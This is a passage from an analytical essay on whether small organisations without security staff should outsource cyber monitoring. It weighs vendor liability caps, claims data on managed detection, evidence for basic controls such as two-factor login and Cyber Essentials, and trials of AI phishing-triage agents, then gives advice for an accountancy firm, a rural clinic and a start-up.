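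None of this applies yet. The House of Lords will consider the Bill again on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The Bill then needs secondary legislation, including thresholds for a significant incident. Compliance Hub (2026), a compliance website, doesn't expect the duties to take effect until around 2028.

Data protection law already fills part of the gap. In Britain and the EU, a vendor of any size that handles personal data for a customer must tell the customer about a breach of that data without undue delay. The customer, here the example firm, then normally has 72 hours to report it to the regulator. But if an intruder has entered the vendor's systems without reaching personal data, the vendor may not have a duty under this law to tell the customer.

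The Cyber Resilience Act covers the products a vendor installs more than the work its analysts do. The Act's list of important products includes antivirus software and firewalls, and some products of this kind may need an outside assessment before sale, according to a European Commission text quoted in *Cyber Resilience Act* (Tsai, 2026). The Act isn't British law, but a British firm should benefit when a vendor ships the same software in Britain and the EU.

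### Should vendors pay more?

The main argument for stronger liability is that vendors can prevent losses that their customers can't see. Suppose an extra £300 a year per customer would let the vendor cut the example firm's chance of a £200,000 loss by one percentage point. That saves £2,000 a year on average, so it is worth doing. But under a £6,000 cap it saves the vendor only £60 in damages, and the firm can't tell whether the vendor has spent the money. A vendor that could owe the full loss would have a good reason to spend the £300.

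Britain's cyber officials have made a similar argument for years. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote in 2025 that companies know how to build secure products but lack enough commercial incentive to do so (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). In October, the government promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for breaches.

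The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, argues that liability would stifle innovation, but its members would have to pay for that liability. A better objection is that nobody could agree on the standard of care vendors should meet, which is why American proposals stalled. Another is that full liability would be expensive. If the firm has a 3% yearly risk of a breach, and every breach costs £200,000, the vendor would have to add £6,000 a year to its price, doubling it. Most breaches cost far less, so the real increase would be smaller, but vendors might still turn away customers with the weakest security.

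If an attacker compromised a vendor and reached 1,000 of its customers, and each lost £200,000, a vendor liable for those losses would owe £200 million. Many vendors would go bankrupt, and their customers would get little compensation. The earlier study of outsourcing contracts also found that liability can discourage a provider from looking for breaches. Liability can also encourage a provider to lock accounts at the slightest suspicion.

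Some reforms would not help the example firm. This month, EU countries must adopt new product liability rules that cover software, including defects caused by missing security updates, and customers won't have to prove negligence. But those rules compensate individuals, not companies. The Law Commission of England and Wales has proposed extending Britain's equivalent law to software and AI, but that law also mainly covers injuries and damage to private property.

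A more sensible contract would raise the cap for specific failures that the vendor controls and that someone can verify afterwards. Examples include leaving mailboxes unmonitored without telling the customer, failing to cancel a key it said it had canceled, or having no analyst on duty when the contract requires one. A cap of ten times the annual fee would expose the vendor to up to £60,000 at the example firm, which is enough to matter without making it liable for every attack. One small firm is unlikely to get such a term, but a buying group of 200 practices could reasonably ask for it.

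## Whether a firm without experts should delegate

A firm may be better off with a vendor even if it would recover little from that vendor after a breach. Its alternatives are to have nobody watching for attacks, rely on a general IT contractor, move its data and software to a large hosted platform, stick to basic precautions, or use a shared or public service. Most of these can be combined. The firm should start with basic precautions because they have the best evidence. Paying someone to watch for attacks day and night probably helps too, but it may not be worth the price for every buyer.

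### Must small organizations outsource?

Rich Mogull is chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group whose members include companies that sell cloud and security services. Mogull (2026), in *Core Collapse*, argues that most small organizations will have to outsource. His argument has four steps:

1. An attacker needs only one way in, and AI is very good at searching for one, whereas a defender has to protect everything.
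2. AI lets attackers exploit a new flaw quickly, but defenders still have to test a fix before they install it.
3. Organizations below the security poverty line can't afford the staff or the AI tools to keep up.
4. They must therefore hand over their security, and also their software and hosting, or suffer repeated breaches.

The argument's first step rests on reasoning rather than data, and it overstates how hard the defender's job has been. Research cited in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) found that only about 5% of known flaws are ever exploited, so a defender who quickly fixes the right ones avoids most of the danger. That research dates from 2021, and AI may have raised the share since then.

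At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 100,000 policy years of claims, provides some evidence for the second step. At-Bay sells managed detection as well as insurance. Ransomware gangs often wait days or weeks after breaking in, but in 2025 a gang called Akira often began encrypting files within hours or minutes. At-Bay attributes Akira's success to its focus on SonicWall devices, not to AI.

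The third step is plausible. Mogull also writes that these organizations are already the main target for ransomware, but in At-Bay's data, companies with revenue under $25 million made ransomware claims about a third as often as those with $25 million to $100 million, though the smaller companies' rate rose by 21% in 2025. Most of these claims predate the much stronger AI models of 2026, so the data can't rule out the collapse Mogull expects.

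Mogull's premises support the view that small organizations need help, but not his conclusion that outsourcing everything is the only way to avoid repeated breaches. He warns that this would concentrate risk in a few providers, but he sees no alternative.

Chris Farris replied a month later on the website of Securosis, a research firm that Mogull founded (RSA Conference, *Rich Mogull*). In *AI Will Accelerate Your Tech Debt*, Farris (2026) argues that nobody can outsource the removal of technical debt, the weaknesses that build up when an organization keeps taking shortcuts with its systems. He compares security providers to credit counselors, who can advise a household but can't pay off its debt. He says an outsider can't undo ten years of bad design decisions, and the worse the systems are, the harder it is to hand them over in a defensible state. Farris too has a commercial interest, because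 he consults for companies through Securosis.

He gives no data, but some in Woods and Seymour's review supports him. In one insurer's study, organizations running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to make a claim. This is a correlation, and an organization that neglects its software probably neglects other things too.

I think Farris is right about systems that an organization has to keep, but less so about those it can replace. If the example firm has an old file server, moving the files to a hosted service removes the server and its flaws. Farris accepts that organizations should abandon some systems instead of repairing them. But moving the files doesn't remove a former employee's account or a folder that everyone can open. Farris describes a waterline below which the cloud company secures the service and above which the customer is responsible for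 its own settings. His main remedy is of little use to an accountancy practice, because it requires finance, security and platform teams to work together.

### Claims data on managed detection

At-Bay found that 60% of Akira's victims had leading endpoint protection software. The only victims that avoided full encryption also had round-the-clock managed detection and response. Two thirds of the attacks came at night or on weekends, when an office manager wouldn't have seen an alert. None of At-Bay's own monitoring customers made an Akira claim in 2025.

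These results are encouraging, but At-Bay leaves out the numbers needed to judge them. It doesn't give the share of monitored companies that Akira encrypted anyway, or the number of monitoring customers it has. If it had 200, and each had a 0.5% chance of an Akira claim that year, the chance of no claims would be 37% even if the monitoring did nothing:

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Companies that pay for monitoring may have been richer or more careful than other companies before they bought it, a difference known as a selection effect.

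Sophos paid for the best-known comparison. According to Sophos' *Quantifying ROI*, the research company Vanson Bourne studied 282 insurance claims from 232 organizations with 50 to 3,000 employees. All the organizations used two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The median claim was $75,000 for organizations with managed detection, 97.5% less than the $3 million for those with endpoint protection alone. The headline of TechTrendsKE's *MDR Users Report 97.5% Fewer Claims Than Endpoint-Only Users* wrongly applies this percentage to the number of claims rather than their size.

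The difference could arise even if monitoring prevented no large losses. Suppose two groups of customers suffer the same attacks. Each group makes four claims of $3 million and also has five small break-ins. The first group's vendor spots the small break-ins, and the customers claim $75,000 for each. The second group never notices them. The median claim is then $75,000 in the first group and $3 million in the second, as in the study.

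ITdaily's *MDR usage reduces compensation for cyber attack by 97.5 percent* reports that organizations with managed detection recovered from ransomware in three days on average. Those with only endpoint protection took 40 days and, oddly, those that ran more advanced detection tools themselves took even longer, at 55 days. Perhaps advanced tools are little use without people to run them, which would support buying a service. But the groups may also have differed in size or in the attacks they faced. Vanson Bourne (2025) describes comparing the number of claims as well as their value, and the number of claims per customer would be much more useful to a buyer than the median.

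### Evidence for basic controls

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies that linked security measures to real incidents. Seven were academic and 11 came from industry, mostly from companies that sell insurance or security. Woods and Seymour both work for the insurer Coalition, and Woods is also at the University of Edinburgh. Exposing fewer systems to attack and installing security updates quickly were the measures most consistently associated with fewer incidents. Moving to cloud email was also associated with fewer insurance claims.

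Results for two-factor login vary widely. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) found in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* that two-factor login cut the risk of a takeover by 99% for business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. They worked for Microsoft, which sells login services. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared 11 security measures across whole organizations, two-factor login was associated with the smallest reduction in claims.

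Both results could be right. If the example firm protects 38 of its 40 accounts, each of the 38 is much safer, but a criminal can still try the other two. Large organizations may also face more skilled attackers. The firm should therefore require two-factor login on every account, including the IT provider's administrator account. It should use an app for this, because Meyer and colleagues found apps more effective than text messages.

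Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organizations for five basic kinds of protection, including prompt updates and access control. Anne W of the NCSC, whose forerunner developed the scheme with industry, reports in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that certified organizations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with certification. In the 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the minister Feryal Clark cited the figure as proof that the scheme works.

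It isn't proof. Fewer than 1% of eligible organizations held a certificate in early 2024, as The Record reported, and they are unlikely to be typical. Suppose that certification has no effect at all, and that careful firms have a 1% chance of a claim each year while careless ones have a 10% chance. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 10% of the others are, the average rates are:

Certified: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

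Uncertified: 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%

Certified firms could make 79% fewer claims even if the certificate did nothing. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which gives an earlier figure of 80%, surveyed 606 organizations that had held a certificate and 516 that never had. Those that had held one thought it highly likely they would have adopted the controls without it, and DSIT's contractor acknowledged that they may already have been more security-minded.

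In the same evaluation, 35% of certified organizations joined mainly because government contracts required it. Comparing these organizations' claims before and after they joined would be a better test. They didn't join simply out of caution, so the comparison would remove some of the selection effect.

The evaluation also repeats a finding that the controls deal with 99% of flaws that attackers can reach from the internet. Woods and Seymour point out that this figure came from four imaginary companies. The researchers picked the flaws at random, whereas real attackers pick the most useful ones. They also assumed the companies installed updates on time.

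Despite these problems, the case for basic controls is fairly strong. Several kinds of study suggest that they work, it is clear how each one stops an attack, and they cost little. Their true effect is probably large but well below 92%.

### AI or human analysts?

The best experiment on AI-assisted monitoring is Microsoft's test of its own product. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional analysts sorted emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Some worked alone, while others saw an AI agent's verdicts and explanations. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, mostly because the agent put the likely ones first and closed the rest. A combined measure of misses and false alarms improved by 77%.

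The 77% depends on the agent having made no mistakes in a small sample with only 11 malicious emails. By the method used earlier for vendor tests, the agent could still miss up to about 24% of malicious emails. Microsoft's own larger samples suggest that it misses about 20%. At that rate, the share of malicious emails caught did not differ significantly with and without the agent.

Bono also planted malicious emails with a false verdict from the agent that they were harmless. Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. Bono concludes that having people review emails the agent has cleared is of little use. But analysts working alone caught most of the planted emails, so a vendor could have analysts recheck a sample of cleared emails with the verdict hidden.

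*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent on attacks in cloud systems. The agent caught 461 of 475 real attacks, or 97.1%, and correctly dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. By the paper's general estimates, experienced analysts typically catch 85 to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70 to 80% of false alarms, but no analysts worked on the same cases. At the example firm, an agent with the same false-alarm rate would flag about 265 of January's 998 harmless alerts, and somebody would have to read them.

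Neither study measured breaches among vendors' customers. At-Bay's claims data doesn't show whether more AI makes a service safer either, because At-Bay credits human experts with stopping Akira but sells its own service as "AI-powered". A buyer therefore has no good reason to choose a service only because it uses more or less AI. An AI agent backed by analysts seems the safest choice, mainly because it can respond at 2 a.m. at a price a small firm can afford.

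### The alternatives compared

In the earlier example, a £6,000 managed detection service cuts the firm's yearly risk of a £200,000 breach from 5% to 3%, of which 1 percentage point comes from the vendor itself. Suppose basic controls halve the risk and cost £1,500 a year, mostly for the IT provider's time.

| Option | Yearly risk | Average yearly loss | Yearly price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
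| No protection | 5% | £10,000 | £0 | £10,000 |
| Basic controls | 2.5% | £5,000 | £1,500 | £6,500 |
| Managed detection | 3% | £6,000 | £6,000 | £12,000 |
| Both | 2% | £4,000 | £7,500 | £11,500 |

Having both basic controls and the vendor is safest, but basic controls alone cost the firm least on average. Adding the vendor to them costs another £6,000 a year and lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, so a breach would have to cost £1.2 million for the vendor to pay for itself. If the chance of a breach through the vendor were 0.1% instead of 1%, the break-even loss would fall to about £430,000. At-Bay's average ransomware claim for companies with revenue under $25 million was $422,000, or about £320,000, and many of those companies are much larger than the example firm.

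The firm could still sensibly buy the monitoring. A loss of £200,000 might close it, and people often pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin. The calculation also leaves out harm to clients whose tax records leak. But insurance covers much of the firm's own loss, so a firm that can afford only one of the two should probably choose insurance.

A general IT contractor is the natural choice to carry out the basic controls, because they know the firm's computers and can install updates, remove old accounts and set up backups. But one person can't watch the computers all night, and may know little more about attacks than the office manager. Nather warned on her blog, Idoneous Security, that organizations relying on whatever IT help they can borrow or rent lack the expertise to maintain decent security controls and monitoring.

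Moving to a hosted platform can remove a common route for ransomware, but it leaves the risk of email fraud. In At-Bay's data, 73% of ransomware attacks began through a VPN, meaning a company's own system for connecting to the office from outside, and none began with an email. A firm with no office server may not need one. At-Bay's Adam Tyra said in Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* that companies with vulnerable VPN devices should replace them with cloud-based access. But email fraud can happen without an office server. Financial fraud made up 30% of At-Bay's claims, and 82% of those cases began with email. The example firm already keeps its email and documents in the cloud, so it has most of this benefit and most of the remaining risk.

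Shared and public services are cheap but limited. The NCSC's Cyber Advisor scheme gives small organizations approved help with the Cyber Essentials controls, but not overnight monitoring. According to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, a certified British firm with turnover under £20 million can also get free insurance if the certificate covers the whole organization, but the maximum of £25,000 is an eighth of the example firm's loss. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a university whose security operations center employed 10 to 20 students alongside two full-time analysts. A group of schools or clinics might copy this, but the student jobs were highly competitive, and a rural area may not have enough good applicants.

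### What stays with the buyer

At a 2011 conference of the legal technology association ILTA, Jeff Ward, who worked at a law firm, said, "You are outsourcing the service, but the problem is still yours". A vendor can monitor systems, sort alerts and respond first, but each of these jobs depends on decisions that only the customer can make.

| What the firm can delegate | What it has to do itself |
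|---|---|
| Watching accounts and sorting alerts | Tell the vendor which records matter most, and when staff travel or suppliers change |
| First response | Decide in advance what the vendor may shut off without asking |
| Running backups | Decide what to keep, and see a file restored |
| Creating and removing accounts | Decide who needs access, and report departures the same day |
| Investigating an attack | Call the bank, the insurer, the regulator and clients |

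None of this takes technical skill. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, even the university's own analysts needed local knowledge of its systems, users and recurring alerts. The office manager already has much of this knowledge, which an outside vendor lacks at the start.

Backups deserve the most care because the firm relies on them if everything else fails. Once a quarter, the office manager can pick a client's file and watch the IT provider restore last week's version. The firm should keep at least one copy where nobody can delete it using the vendor's credentials or the IT provider's everyday account.

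Knowing whom to call about a fraud can save a firm a lot of money. Of At-Bay's customers who reported a fraud within three days, 70% got some money back, compared with 53% of those who took four to 14 days and 28% of those who took 15 to 30. At-Bay pays less when it recovers money, so it has a reason to encourage quick calls, but the customer benefits from them too. The office manager should call the bank as soon as a payment looks wrong, without waiting for the vendor to finish investigating.

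### Three buyers

The example firm should start with two-factor login on every account, automatic updates, tested backups and a rule that someone phones to confirm any change of bank details. It should then buy insurance, followed by managed detection. A cheaper service that monitors only the cloud accounts may suit it better than one that also covers every laptop. If the partners can't afford any service, the basic controls will still stop many of the attacks the firm is likely to face.

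A rural clinic has a stronger case for monitoring. Suppose it has 15 staff and an X-ray machine whose computer runs an old version of Windows that the manufacturer won't let anyone change. This is the kind of debt Farris means, and no vendor can remove it. The IT contractor can put the machine on a separate network so an intruder on the reception computer can't easily reach it. An attack that closes the clinic can also harm patients who have no other doctor nearby. At-Bay's average ransomware claim in healthcare was $675,000, though that average includes much larger organizations.

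The clinic should therefore pay for someone to monitor its systems at night, ideally through a regional health body that already does this for a hospital. It must decide which computers the vendor may disconnect without calling first, because cutting off the wrong one could delay treatment. If it moves patient records to a hosted platform, it also needs a printed list of the day's appointments and medications for when the internet fails.

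Suppose a software start-up has 12 programmers, no security expert, and a product that stores other companies' staff schedules. Most of Mogull's advice is no help because the start-up already rents its hosting. Its biggest risk may be a mistake in its own code that lets one customer read another's data. A managed detection service might miss this, because the intruder would be a paying customer using the product normally. The start-up can hire someone to test the code and pay a vendor to watch its laptops and cloud accounts, but its own programmers have to fix what the tester finds.

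The start-up could also have one of its programmers spend a few months learning to secure the product, an option the other two mostly lack. That programmer could then judge a tester's report and a vendor's answers. This is probably a better first step for the start-up than buying any monitoring service.
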